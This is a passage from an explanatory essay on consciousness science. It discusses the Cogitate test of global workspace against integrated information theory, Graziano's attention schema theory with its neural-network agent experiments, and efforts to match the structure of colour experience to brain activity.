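2. In the human brain, broadcasting something new ignites the prefrontal cortex.
3. When a picture vanishes, the viewer becomes conscious of the blank screen, so there is something new to broadcast.
4. Electrodes in the prefrontal cortex can detect the ignition.
5. Therefore they will record a burst shortly after the picture vanishes.

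They recorded no such burst, so at least one of the first four statements is false, but the result does not show which. Dehaene rejects the third. He thinks participants briefly became conscious of each picture and then turned to other thoughts before it disappeared. Nothing in the task depended on when a picture disappeared, so perhaps nobody attended to that moment. He adds that participants may never have been aware of which way a face was turned.

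For other failures he rejects the fourth statement. In his view, prefrontal neurons that represent different things are intermingled, so an electrode that pools tens of thousands of them will blur their signals. In lecture slides, Dehaene (2026) cites recordings from single prefrontal neurons in monkeys. The monkeys' eye movements revealed which of two rival motions they were seeing, upward or downward, and neurons tuned to each motion switched on and off with the percept.

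Ferrante and colleagues answered the first of these defences by arguing that the change from a picture to a blank screen clearly changes what a person experiences, so a workspace that holds the contents of experience should register it somehow. Dehaene had also accepted the design in advance, including its assumption that participants would see each picture for as long as it was on the screen. In a separate experiment that included a surprise memory test, the consortium checked that people were conscious of the pictures, but remembering a picture doesn't show how long the person was conscious of it.

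If Dehaene is right about wandering minds, Tononi's success on the second question also loses its value. Some electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the picture was on screen. This activity tracked people's experience if they were aware of the picture that whole time, but only the picture if their awareness ended earlier. The recordings are the same either way, and nobody measured how long participants stayed aware of each picture. Mckilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, gives this kind of limited access to consciousness as one reason it may be difficult to decide between theories. Francis Fallon and Pitts, who both worked on Cogitate, have since written in The Transmitter questioning the assumption, which matters here, that experience is a continuous stream.

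Tononi, Koch and the neurologist Melanie Boly responded to the missing synchrony in much the same way. Their central claim is that an experience is a cause–effect structure. To derive a prediction from this, they assumed that the most integrated part of the human brain lies towards the back of the cortex, that neurons for a whole face and neurons for its contours have overlapping causes and effects, and that such neurons will probably fire in step in the gamma band. After the results they kept the first two assumptions and suggested that the frequency band might be wrong, or that 12 electrodes were too few. The data give some reason to doubt the suggestion about frequency, because the synchrony at lower frequencies did not last either. The three also objected that the consortium had loosened its planned rule for choosing electrodes, but Ferrante and colleagues report similar results when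 they analysed only the more active electrodes.

The three also concluded that the results corroborate their claim that areas at the back of the cortex are sufficient for consciousness and that the prefrontal cortex is not necessary. The experiment could not show this, because every participant had a working prefrontal cortex, and many of the electrodes in it responded to the pictures. To show that the back is sufficient, researchers would have to find people who still see normally while their prefrontal cortex is not working. Dehaene also points out that neurons at the back keep responding selectively to pictures during general anaesthesia, so a signal there does not show that the person is seeing anything.

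Such adjustments are a normal part of science. The consortium followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that researchers may protect a theory's core by revising the assumptions around it, provided that the revisions lead to new predictions and some of these succeed. He called a research programme degenerating if its revisions only accommodate failures. Negro, in *(Dis)confirming Theories of Consciousness and Their Predictions*, wants the field to develop criteria of this kind for judging how a result affects a theory.

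By that standard Dehaene's defence is respectable, because it leads to an experiment. If he is right, a burst should appear when the disappearance matters to the viewer, which he suggests testing by showing an object that slips behind a screen. He also proposes asking participants how long they kept each image in mind. Tononi's side can point to recordings in monkeys with many more electrodes in early visual cortex. If these new tests fail too and the theorists again change only the surrounding assumptions, Lakatos's charge of degeneration will be hard to avoid.

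### Front and back of the brain

News reports often described the contest as one between the front and the back of the brain. Evidence about location can count against a theory. For example, if researchers established that the prefrontal cortex contributes nothing to seeing, that would be strong evidence against workspace theory as Dehaene presents it, and against many higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state becomes conscious when the brain represents that state to itself.

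But evidence about location cannot separate theories that predict the same location. When the results were announced in 2023, Ned Block remarked that support for the back of the brain did not specifically support integrated information theory. Victor Lamme also expects the activity that matters for seeing to be in the visual areas, but he explains it differently, through signals that travel back from later visual areas to earlier ones. The same problem arises at the front of the brain. Quanta Magazine reports that the theorists who met to plan the experiments never found predictions different enough to separate workspace theory from higher-order theories, so they left higher-order theories to another collaboration. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson of Cogitate is that the problem lies as much in the measurements as in the theories, because researchers measured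 signals that several theories share.

Neither theory's central claims mention a location in the brain. In the debate published as *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), Dehaene calls it a common error to equate his theory with claims about prefrontal areas, because workspace neurons are spread over many regions. He still predicts that prefrontal neurons will take part in representing any conscious content. When asked what would challenge the theory, he names evidence that people can experience two incompatible contents at the same moment, which has nothing to do with location. Tononi's side allows that any prefrontal region with the right grid-like wiring could belong to the conscious part of the brain. Even in the experiment, the regions assigned to the two theories overlapped. The one prefrontal electrode that behaved roughly as Dehaene had predicted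 lay in the inferior frontal sulcus, a groove in the frontal lobe that was also on the extended list of regions for integrated information theory.

Ferrante and colleagues tested the biology proposed by each theory because, they say, the mathematical or computational core of either theory is difficult to test directly. They acknowledge that a theorist could change the biology and keep the core. They did not measure Φ in anyone or test whether global availability is what an experience consists of.

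Even if every prediction on Dehaene's side had succeeded, with a prefrontal burst at the start and end of each picture and a clear code for every detail, all five readings of area A, from cause to identity to mere consequence, would have remained open. Perfect results for Tononi would have left the same choice, because his theory predicts sustained, synchronised activity at the back of the cortex, but that activity is not itself a cause–effect structure. The experiment was designed to test where, when and how activity appears while people see, not why that activity should come with seeing. Dehaene makes a related point, noting that the methods were purely correlational.

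### The scoreboard and the pseudoscience letter

When the consortium announced its results in New York in June 2023, it displayed them on a large screen in green and red. Integrated information theory had more green, and the audience reacted as if it had won. Dehaene later complained that the hurdles for integrated information theory had been lower, and he had a point, because counting green marks treats safe and risky predictions alike. Any physiologist would expect visual areas to respond while a picture is in view, so this success gives little support to integrated information theory in particular. Workspace theory made the riskier prediction, since a burst in the prefrontal cortex when a picture disappears is much less expected without that theory.

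Hakwan Lau, who has developed his own higher-order theory and had attended the Seattle workshop, reviewed the paper for Nature that summer. According to The New York Times (2025), he thought the consortium had not laid out carefully enough where in the brain it would test each theory, and he doubted that the project meaningfully tested the theories. He posted his review online.

The consortium did change its list of regions during the project. Its first list, from 2021, used a coarse map of the cortex, and it asked the theorists for finer regions, which it approved in June 2022. By then the researchers had begun trial analyses on the first third of the data but had not analysed the rest. They report that the theorists' final regions matched their own earlier list. This fairly answers the suspicion that somebody chose regions to suit the results, but not Lau's broader complaint, which would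 apply even to a perfectly drawn map.

In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter, which Lau helped write, calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that Cogitate had not tested the theory's fundamental claims, and that the theory would make even plants a little conscious if they integrate information. They also said that researchers have a duty to protect the public from misinformation. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* expanded their case in Nature Neuroscience in 2025. Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal that the letter "had much fervor and little fact", and described the new article as an attempt at damage control.

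The signatories were right that the experiment did not test the core of integrated information theory, as the consortium accepts. But it didn't test the core of workspace theory either, and few people call that theory pseudoscience. Barrett and colleagues make a better argument against integrated information theory, which is that its mathematics leaves Φ without a defined value for a real brain. That is a serious defect, but the theory also made a public prediction about synchrony, which failed. A strange consequence, such as conscious plants, may be a reason to think that a theory is false, but it does not show that the theorists have stopped doing science.

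The letter's concern about the public is easier to defend. Someone who heard in 2023 that integrated information theory had come out ahead could have taken this as evidence for everything the theory implies, including its claims about plants and machines. The experiment supported only the unsurprising claim that visual areas keep information about a visible picture. FORRT's *IIT vs. GNWT and the meaning of evidence in consciousness science* summarises a post by a researcher with the same worry, who thought the risk was greatest for theories with unusual metaphysics.

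### Whether theory has run ahead of the data

Cogitate was unusual for its field. Itay Yaron, Mudrik, Melloni and Pitts compiled a database of 412 experiments from 365 articles published between 2001 and 2019. Researchers had interpreted the results of every experiment in light of at least one of four leading theories, but had designed only 35% of the experiments in advance to test a theory. Just 7% tested more than one theory, and 15% ended up challenging one. Cleeremans, in *Theory as adversarial collaboration*, concludes that there is almost no dialogue between supporters of the four theories.

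Researchers' methods also largely determined what they found. According to Lab Manager's *The Nature of the Experiment Largely Determines Its Result*, an algorithm given only an experiment's methods could predict with 80% success which theory the experiment would support. If workspace theorists tend to ask participants for reports and their rivals tend not to, each group can keep finding support for its own view without anyone being careless or dishonest.

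The number of theories has grown. Seth and Bayne listed 22 biological theories in their 2022 review, and a 2021 survey found 29. Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* reports that the writer Robert Kuhn counted more than 200 in 2024, including many that are not about the brain. These totals depend on what each author counts as a theory, so they do not measure a rate of growth, but nobody has shown the number to be falling. Lau told The New York Times that he did not have the impression that the Cogitate results had affected the two theories.

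In October 2026, Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale, neuroscientists at the Western Institute for Neuroscience in Ontario, answered no to the question in the title of their Neuron article, *Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?* Highfield (2026), a friend of Owen, describes their case in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* They argue that a theory built on sufficiently abstract principles can accommodate nearly any result, because its proponents can treat negative findings as problems of implementation and quietly change their predictions. They regard the core claims of the grand theories as often "too vague, too flexible, or too metaphysical to fail decisively". They cite Cogitate as an example, since the data challenged predictions from both sides and both theories survived largely intact. Owen and Goodale had also signed the 2025 critique of integrated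 information theory.

Their main example of a better approach comes from Owen's work. Twenty years ago, most clinicians assumed that patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but show no outward sign of awareness, were oblivious. Owen's team asked one such patient to imagine playing tennis or walking around her home, and a scanner showed the same brain responses as in healthy volunteers. Later, some patients used these mental tasks to answer yes-or-no questions. Owen and Goodale stress that this work began with a practical question, whether a scanner could reveal awareness that bedside tests miss, and that no grand theory predicted the result. They want researchers to collect solid data first, as physics did centuries ago with careful observations of things like falling bodies and the motion of the planets.

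The comparison with Owen's patients is persuasive about what is useful but bears little on explanation. A patient who follows an instruction by imagining tennis is very probably aware, and doctors need to know that. They cannot learn from the scan why the activity goes with awareness, and Owen did not need that explanation. Clinicians have also benefited from a grand theory, since the perturbational complexity index grew out of work on integrated information theory.

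Crick and Koch also recommended something like collecting data first in 1990, when they set aside the hard questions and looked for the correlate. When Koch conceded his wager in 2023, the field had plenty of data but no agreed way to choose among the candidates. More data of the same kind might well have left him in the same position.

Seth gives the other main reply, which is that contests such as Cogitate are worthwhile even if they rule out no theory, because they force theorists to be precise. Before the project, Dehaene's published theory did not make clear that the prefrontal cortex should respond when a picture goes away. Now he has to explain why it did not respond, and other researchers can decide whether they believe him. Seth told The New York Times that the best outcome to hope for is that people other than the theorists change their minds. He seems right about the anatomy and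 timing, but the objection about the core claims remains, because they were as hard to test after the project as before it.

Nautilus mentions another collaboration, INTREPID, which tests integrated information theory against theories that explain perception as the brain's predictions about the causes of its sensory signals. The Cogitate researchers designed a second experiment in which people play a video game while faces and objects appear on the screen, and then say whether they noticed them. This provides the contrast between seen and unseen pictures that Dehaene found lacking in the first experiment. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from many single neurons and also switch neurons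 off. Switching neurons off is necessary to test integrated information theory's prediction that disabling an already silent neuron changes the experience. However, the experimenters would have to infer any change in an animal's experience from its behavior.

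## Attention schema theory and the charge that its rivals only describe

Cogitate did not test the core claim of either theory, and a theory that passed such a test might still not explain experience. In *Consciousness explained or described?*, Schurger and Graziano (2022) argue that showing that experience always goes with a global workspace, or with integrated information, would establish a law without explaining it. They make an exception for attention schema theory, which Graziano himself has developed since 2011. According to this theory, the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of attention, and people believe they have an inner experience because of what that model contains.

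### The argument that the leading theories are laws

Schurger and Graziano start from dictionary definitions, in which a law describes a regularity and a theory explains it. Newton's law gives the force between two masses and makes excellent predictions, but Newton could not say what passes between the masses to produce the force. Einstein explained the force by proposing that space-time curves.

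1. A theory of a phenomenon has to say how and why it comes about. An account of the circumstances in which it occurs is a law, however well it predicts.
2. The phenomenon that a theory of consciousness is supposed to explain is subjective experience.
3. The leading accounts all say that when conditions X, Y and Z are met, consciousness happens.
4. None of them says why experience should come with those conditions.
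5. So they are competing laws of consciousness.

Schurger and Graziano do not mean the charge as an insult, and they note that most of these theorists never claimed to solve the hard problem. They think Crick and Koch were sensible to look for correlates first, but that nobody admitted this also meant giving up on explanation. They compare descriptive theories to the statement that heating milk reduces the risk of disease, which is true and useful but becomes an explanation only when someone adds that the heat kills the microorganisms responsible.

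A theory's successful predictions do not show that it explains consciousness, because laws that only describe also make predictions. Workspace theorists can explain the attentional blink, but the blink is a fact about information processing that affects what people see. Closing one's eyes also affects what one sees, yet an account of eyelids is not an account of visual experience. Schurger and Graziano make a similar argument about the perturbational complexity index. No known injury removes experience and leaves every other brain function intact, so a reliable consciousness meter might be detecting perception instead, since brain damage tends to affect perception and experience about equally.

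### Higher-order thought theory

Their third example, after the workspace and integrated information, is higher-order thought theory, whose best-known defender is the philosopher David Rosenthal. He holds that a mental state is conscious when the person represents themselves as being in it. Suppose a driver stops at a red light while thinking about dinner. The driver's brain has registered the light, but on Rosenthal's view the driver consciously sees it only if the brain also represents that the driver is seeing it. This second representation need not be a sophisticated or human-like thought, according to the summary in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026).

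Later work by Lau and Rosenthal added that the prefrontal cortex produces these higher-order representations. Schurger and Graziano point out that this is a separate claim, so either could be true without the other.

A patient known as GY provides some evidence for the theory. He has extensive damage to his left primary visual cortex and reports seeing almost nothing on his right side, yet he can often correctly guess what is there, a condition called blindsight. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, describe an experiment in which he judged whether a vertical grating was above or below a horizontal one. The experimenters used much fainter gratings on his normal side so that he did about equally well on both sides (76% correct on the normal side, 79% on the blind side). He reported seeing the gratings on 43% of normal-side trials and 3%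 of blind-side trials. He could also bet money on each answer or take a coin flip instead. He bet about equally often on both sides, but his bets better matched whether he was right on the normal side (a correlation of 0.52, against 0.30 on the blind side).

A higher-order theorist would expect this, since on his blind side GY had the information about the gratings but a poorer grasp of his own seeing. But GY is a single patient, and even if the pattern held for everyone, it would not explain why representing oneself as seeing red should make the seeing feel like anything. Rosenthal's defenders can answer that what a state is like for a person is how that person's mental life appears to them, and that the higher-order thought is this appearance. This makes the link less arbitrary than "when X, then experience", but a critic will still ask why a thought about seeing red should amount to a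 felt appearance when a thought about the boiling point of water does not.

### Whether a law would be enough

The line between laws and explanations is less sharp than Schurger and Graziano's argument requires. Newton's law explains why the moon stays in orbit and why the tides follow the moon, but not why masses attract each other. Einstein's theory explains the attraction, but not why mass curves space-time. Whether an account describes or explains therefore depends on the question someone asks, and physicists' explanations also stop at regularities that they accept without explanation. Schurger and Graziano mention that philosophers have written a great deal about this, but choose not to enter the debate.

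Chalmers would be content with laws, so saying that he had found only a law would not be much of a criticism. He takes experience to be a basic feature of the world, so he expects basic "psychophysical" laws to connect it to physical processes. A doctor could use a complete set of these laws to determine which patients are conscious and of what, and the laws would explain each experience as Newton's law of gravitation explains each orbit.

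The current accounts of consciousness would make poor basic laws. Schurger and Graziano give the example that physicists can measure the pull between two lead balls and compare it with Newton's formula, but nobody can check a prediction about a sea slug's experience against the experience itself. Someone who calculated Φ for the slug would have to trust that Φ tracks consciousness and not something that merely accompanies it in humans. The basic laws of physics also apply everywhere and use exactly defined quantities, whereas workspaces and higher-order thoughts belong to complicated systems and have no agreed minimum size. If theorists can repair its mathematics for real brains, Φ is a better candidate in this respect, because Tononi applies it to any physical system.

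Schurger and Graziano are right that these accounts leave the link to experience unexplained, but that alone would not disqualify an account that offered a precise, checkable basic law.

### A model of attention

Graziano avoids the need for such a law by changing what has to be explained. He uses "attention" to mean a physical process in which brain signals compete, and the winners grow stronger and have more influence on memory, decisions and movement. Attention can be automatic, as when a loud bang drowns out everything else, or controlled, as when someone in a café keeps reading while people talk at the next table.

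Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, compare the control of attention with the control of an arm. To reach for a cup, the brain needs to know where the arm is and how it will respond to a command, so it keeps a running model of the body, the body schema. A person whose arm is numb and hidden from view has trouble moving it accurately, or even holding it still. Control engineers have a general principle that a good controller contains a model of the thing it controls, which goes back to a 1970 paper by Conant and Ashby. Graziano proposes that the brain follows this principle for attention too, by building a model of it called the "attention schema".

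In the café, the control loop would begin with the reader's attention schema, which represents where attention is, how strongly it is fixed there, and whether something is drawing it away. The schema also predicts, for example, that the reader will not remember a page read while listening to the next table. When the conversation starts to pull attention away, the schema registers the shift. The control system compares this with the reader's goal, strengthens the signals from the page and suppresses those from the conversation. The schema updates, and the loop starts again. Without the schema, the conversation could still capture attention, but the control system would have poor information about what to correct.

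The schema leaves out neurons, synapses and competing signals, since the brain doesn't need those details to steer attention. It represents attention as something with no physical parts that can take hold of a word or a sound, make it vivid and let the person act on it. Graziano thinks people are describing this simplified model when they describe subjective awareness. In the statement "I am aware of the apple", a model of the self supplies the "I", the visual system supplies the apple, and the attention schema supplies the "am aware of".

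Graziano calls this a version of higher-order thought theory because a model of attention represents one of the brain's own processes. The difference is that he does not think the higher-order representation makes a person conscious. He thinks the person believes they are conscious because the representation contains that information.

Attention is a good candidate for what the model represents because it closely tracks what people say they are conscious of. In one experiment, people watching a video of a basketball game failed to see a man in a gorilla suit walk across the scene. Some researchers argue that people can be conscious of things they are not attending to, such as objects in the corner of the eye. Graziano replies that attention can extend beyond the point where the eyes are looking. *Conscious experience and emotion* supports his view and attributes many such claims to a failure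 to separate attention from the mechanisms that control it.

### Why people say they are conscious

In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) asks where neurons get the information that an experience is present, a question other theorists rarely ask. Suppose Bob looks at an apple and says, "There's an apple." Neuroscientists can follow the chain from the light in his eyes through the visual cortex to his speech muscles. Bob then adds that he has a subjective experience of the apple. Neurons drive this speech too, so some of them must carry the information that he is having an experience.

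Graziano draws two arrows between neurons and experience. Arrow A runs from neurons to experience and represents the widely discussed explanatory gap. Arrow B runs from experience back to neurons, and without it, experience would play no part in a person's saying that he has it. The brain also contains a complicated pattern of blood flow, but a person cannot report it by introspection because, as far as anyone knows, no neurons turn it into information that reaches his thoughts. So having something in the brain is not enough to make a person believe it is there. If experience were a separate product of the brain, Graziano argues, some neurons would need receptors to detect it.

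The problem is serious for anyone who thinks experience is a further effect of brain activity. It is less serious for someone who thinks the two are identical, since the activity that is the experience can drive speech in the ordinary way. But blood flow is physical too, so even this person has to explain how the brain gets information about the state it is in. A workspace that broadcasts the apple carries information about the apple but not about experiencing it. Graziano suggests that workspace theorists add a model of the workspace to its contents. He makes a parallel suggestion for integrated information theory, although he doubts that neurons can detect how integrated the brain's information is.

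The "meta-problem" of consciousness, which Chalmers named in 2018, is to explain why people think they have an experience that is hard to explain. Illusionists, such as Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish, think that solving it leaves nothing more to do. In the most extreme version of illusionism, the brain's model of experience represents nothing at all. Graziano doubts this, because evolution is unlikely to have shaped the brain to spend energy modelling something that does not exist. He prefers to call experience a caricature, a distorted picture of attention, which is real.

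This account differs from all five readings of area A. It holds that attention shapes the schema and the schema shapes the belief, both through ordinary causation. On this view, there is no further experience of the kind Bob describes for the activity to cause, constitute or be identical with.

### An agent that plays catch

Part of this proposal is that a model of attention should make attention easier to control, and this can be tested without settling anything about experience. The claim is not obvious, since a thermostat keeps a room warm with almost no model of the room.

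Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained a small neural network to catch a ball on a display of 10 by 10 pixels. The ball, a single black pixel, falls from the top row to the bottom in ten steps, first diagonally and then straight down, so its starting point does not reveal where it will land. The other pixels turn black or grey at random at each step, except those inside a "spotlight" of 3 by 3 pixels. The spotlight starts on the ball, and the agent then has to move both the spotlight and a paddle at the bottom. The agent gains half a point for each step on which the ball is in the spotlight and loses half a point otherwise. It gains two points for a catch and loses two for a miss.

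The attention schema is a second grid on which a black square marks the position of the spotlight. It contains no information about the ball. The schema is useful because the spotlight can be hard to find in the noisy display. The spotlight produces a clean patch with at most one black pixel, but nine random pixels look like that about one time in 50. The spotlight has 64 possible positions, so a single frame will often contain a false match.

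After 150,000 training games, the agent scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking the ball and about 0.8 out of 2 for catching it. When Wilterson and Graziano blanked out the schema in a trained agent, both scores fell sharply. When they trained agents without it from the start, the tracking score reached only about 0.4. They acknowledge that a larger network or longer training might have let the agent learn the task without the schema.

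They had also built the schema in by hand. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, asked whether an agent would develop one by itself. They gave a similar agent a spare grid with a black square that the agent could move independently of the spotlight, and no instruction about what the square was for. The table gives average scores, out of 4 for tracking and 2 for catching.

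| Agent | Tracking | Catching |
|---|---|---|
| Free square, moved as the agent learned to move it | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square fixed to copy the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Free square, with its moves made random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| No square during training | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent had learned to use the square to keep track of its own attention. The square gave useful hints about the spotlight's position without copying it. A separate network located the spotlight 60% of the time from the display alone and 81% from the display and square together. The square helped most at moderate levels of noise. When every pixel outside the spotlight was black, the spotlight was easy to see and the agent hardly needed the square.

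This supports Graziano's claim about control but also limits it. A schema is useful when a system cannot easily tell where its attention is, and nobody has shown how often the brain has this difficulty. Piefke and colleagues note that the brain suppresses unattended signals, which might make attention easier to locate, while distracting objects in ordinary scenes might make it harder. They had also supplied the square and restricted it to three moves, so the agent did not learn its schema from scratch.

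Graziano thinks people follow one another's attention with the same kind of model they use for their own. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the idea in networks that sorted pictures, for example into golf balls and garbage trucks. Some networks also learned to predict their own attention, which gave them an attention schema. Other networks then had to tell real attention patterns from scrambled ones. Networks with a schema judged the patterns more accurately, and their own patterns were easier for others to judge. Pairs with schemas also did better at painting a scene together. Making networks more complex in another way did not produce these gains.

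None of these experiments concerns experience, a point *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) makes about the 2021 agent. Wilterson and Graziano answer both yes and no to whether their agent is conscious, because it has a simple version of some of the information that leads people to believe they are conscious. They imagine this information put into words, as a report of a movable something that can encompass the ball. But the agent never made such a report, so they did not test the step from having a schema to believing in an inner experience.

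### Attention without awareness

If awareness is the brain's model of attention, stimuli that people are unaware of should still be able to attract their attention, but people should control that attention badly. Thorat and Chopra reviewed the relevant experiments in September 2026. They looked for cases where awareness changed how people used information, and where the difference was not simply due to the unseen stimulus being weaker.

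Their best case for attention is a 2006 experiment by Tsushima and colleagues. Participants had to spot two digits in a rapid stream of letters while dots drifted in the background. When 5% of the dots moved together, too few for people to tell the direction, performance on the digits dropped sharply. When 20% moved together and the motion was easy to see, there was no detectable drop. When the experimenters lowered the contrast of the dots, more of them had to move together for people to see the direction, and the percentage that hurt performance most rose too. Tsushima and colleagues propose that motion too weak to see still activates visual areas but does not prompt the prefrontal cortex to suppress it.

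A 1997 experiment by McCormick also fits this pattern. A cue flashed on one side of the screen, and participants knew that the target would usually appear on the opposite side. When they saw the cue, they responded faster to targets opposite it. When they did not see it, they responded faster to targets on the cue's own side, so the cue had drawn their attention and they had failed to redirect it. But McCormick did not check that the unseen cues conveyed as much information as the seen ones, and people may need a stronger signal to use a rule than to be distracted.

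Awareness does not improve every ability. In a 2015 experiment by Keizer and colleagues, people linked the orientation of a striped patch to its position about as well when they had not seen the patch as when they had. This makes the link between awareness and control more informative, and it counts against treating simple binding, which was central to Crick and Koch's hypothesis, as a mark of consciousness.

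Thorat and Chopra conclude that awareness is most clearly associated with control of attention. Wilterson and Graziano count such control among the few abilities "known to categorically break down" without awareness, but one strong case and several weaker ones do not support "categorically". The evidence also does not favour an attention schema over other explanations. Thorat and Chopra warn that a stronger signal might produce both awareness and control without the two sharing a mechanism. A workspace theorist could call this ignition and say that information has to reach the prefrontal cortex before anyone can use it to steer attention. To find evidence favouring Graziano's explanation, experimenters would have to disturb the model of attention without changing the strength of the signal.

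### Explaining belief in experience and explaining experience

The most common objection is that people have experiences and do not merely think they have them. In *Consciousness and the attention schema*, Graziano (2020) responds to a group of commentaries and lists several that raise this objection, including Rosenthal's. Schurger and Graziano concede that the theory does not explain consciousness if the word means the felt qualities of experience. They reply, with a story, that this may be the wrong thing to explain.

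Ancient scholars want to know how the sun's fire goes out in the west each evening and lights again in the east by morning. One of them, Jake, proposes that the sun never goes out and that the turning earth hides it. He is right, and his account also explains why the sun seems to set, but the others could accuse him of cheating because he denies the event they wanted explained. Schurger and Graziano make a similar point about ghosts. If someone fully explained why people believe in ghosts, and every attempt to detect one had failed, nothing would be left to explain.

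Critics can answer that Jake dropped only a bad description of the evidence. He still accepts that it gets dark every night, and he explains why. In the case of consciousness, Graziano takes the evidence to be what people say and believe, while his critics take it to be the look of the apple and the hurt of the headache, which they think he has not explained. The philosopher John Searle gave the usual reason for thinking that the comparison fails. The sun can seem to go out when it has not, but if it seems to someone that they are in pain, they are in pain.

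Graziano would say that the two sides mean different things by "seem." On his view, for a pain to seem present is just for the brain to represent it as present and to act and speak accordingly. He also denies that certainty can settle the matter, because "I know I have a feeling because I feel it" is circular, and a person with an attention schema would be just as certain whether or not experience involved anything more than the schema.

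This shows that certainty is weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. The visual system also builds a simplified model of the apple, which explains why Bob believes in the apple, and the apple exists. Explaining a belief discredits it only if the explanation shows that people would hold it even if it were false. Graziano relies on Arrow B to show this, but that argument has little force against someone who thinks the feeling is neural activity.

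Calling experience a caricature leaves unclear which part of the picture is wrong. If people are wrong only in thinking that experience is non-physical, Levine can still ask why a physical pain hurts. If they are also wrong that anything hurts, in the sense they mean, then Graziano is a full illusionist, and Dennett, Frankish and the psychologist Susan Blackmore ask why he will not say so. He answers that nobody calls a properly working body schema an illusion. Schurger and Graziano say both that the theory does not deny the existence of consciousness and that there is no "magic consciousness essence". Most materialists would accept both statements and still want to know why a headache hurts.

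Attention schema theory attributes the belief that awareness is non-physical to details missing from the brain's model of attention. But the body schema also leaves out muscles and bones, and people do not conclude that their arms are immaterial. A model can omit a detail without representing it as absent, so the omissions alone cannot explain the belief. Graziano and Webb's partial answer is that attention, unlike an arm, has no visible shape, border or exact location, so a model of it has nothing tangible to depict. A direct test would be to give an artificial agent an attention schema and a language, without exposing it to human talk about consciousness, and see whether it began to describe something inside itself with no physical parts.

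Other commentators ask why Graziano singles out attention when consciousness includes so much else. He replies that the schema supplies only what all experiences have in common, the "am aware of" that is the same for a hamburger, a birdsong or a memory. Other models have to supply whatever makes one experience different from another. When Bob looks from a green apple to a blue cup, his attention schema may represent nothing new except that his attention has moved, and his visual system alone represents the difference between the colours.

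## Matching the structure of experience to the structure of brain activity

Graziano leaves it to the visual system to distinguish a green apple from a blue cup. Other researchers focus on explaining such differences, asking why each experience has the character it has rather than why brain activity comes with any experience at all. Some experiences are more alike than others. For example, orange looks more like red than like green. If the brain's responses to these colours resemble one another in the same way, the match might supply part of the missing link between brain activity and experience.

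### Seth's "real problem"

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has argued for this change of question for more than fifteen years. In *Explanatory Correlates of Consciousness* (2009), he proposed that researchers look for brain processes that both accompany experience and account for some general property of it. He listed four such properties: every conscious scene is unified yet only one of a vast number of possible scenes, it presents the world from a point of view, it comes with emotion or mood, and it usually includes a sense of acting on purpose.

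Seth's candidates for the first of his four properties included causal density, the fraction of interactions in a network where the past activity of one part improves predictions of another beyond what the second part's own past allows. Parts that behave identically add nothing to predictions of each other, and neither do parts that do not influence each other. Causal density is therefore high only when the parts are both connected and different, as the elements of a conscious scene seem to be. In Murray Shanahan's simulation of neurons arranged in clusters, causal density peaked when the links between clusters were of intermediate strength. Like Tononi, Seth starts from properties of experience, but he does not claim that the experience is identical with the quantity.

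Anil Seth now calls the task the "real problem" of consciousness. In NeuroBanter's *The real problem* (2016), he wrote that scientists can make progress on the physical basis of consciousness without explaining why it exists at all. In Technology Networks' *Beast Machines and Hallucination Networks*, his question is how mechanisms in the brain and body can "explain, predict and control properties of consciousness". He hopes that answering it will dissolve the hard problem rather than solve it.

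### How to compare the two structures

The most developed method for comparing experiences with brain states comes from neurophenomenal structuralism. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, base this position on two assumptions. The first is that each experience is distinguished from all others by its relations to them. Orange, for example, is the colour that looks similar to both red and yellow and very different from turquoise. The second is that relations among brain states mirror the relations among experiences. The brain states don't need to have the qualities of the experiences, such as being orange, as long as the pattern of similarities and differences matches.

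A researcher can test for a match in four steps.

1. Show people pairs of stimuli and ask how alike they look, or find the smallest difference that people can notice.
2. Turn the answers into a map on which more similar experiences lie closer together.
3. Record the brain's response to each stimulus. If a scanner measures activity at 100 points, each response is a list of 100 numbers, and the researcher can calculate how far apart any two lists are.
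4. Check whether the stimuli that lie close together on the first map also lie close together on the second.

Fink and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 2009 experiment by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger, who used functional MRI to record responses to eight colours. The colours were equally light and evenly spaced on a circle centred on grey in a standard colour space, where distance is meant to reflect how different two colours look. Brouwer and Heeger reduced the activity patterns in each brain region to the two dimensions that captured most of the variation, and plotted them.

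In V4, a later visual area than primary visual cortex, the patterns formed a closed loop in the order of the hue circle, with the pattern for red nearer to the one for orange than to the one for green. Primary visual cortex showed no such loop, although a decoder could identify the colours better from its activity than from V4's. In MT+, a region better known for responding to motion, the patterns were scattered at random. Brouwer and Heeger repeated the analysis in 2013 with a different colour space, and V4 again gave the best match.

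A search for activity that carries information about colour would therefore have favoured primary visual cortex, whereas the structural test favours V4. Fink and colleagues argue that a region that fails to preserve the structure of colour experience cannot be its neural correlate, however well its activity correlates with colour. They consider V4 the best current candidate but acknowledge that its match is imperfect and that another region might do equally well.

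One weakness of the experiment as evidence about experience is that its map of experience came from an industrial standard rather than the participants' own judgements. Fink and colleagues want researchers to map each person's experience separately, because colour experience varies between people. *From color encoding to color perception* describes a project that does this, with magnetic recordings and colour judgements from the same eight people, who each saw hundreds of colours over 16,200 trials.

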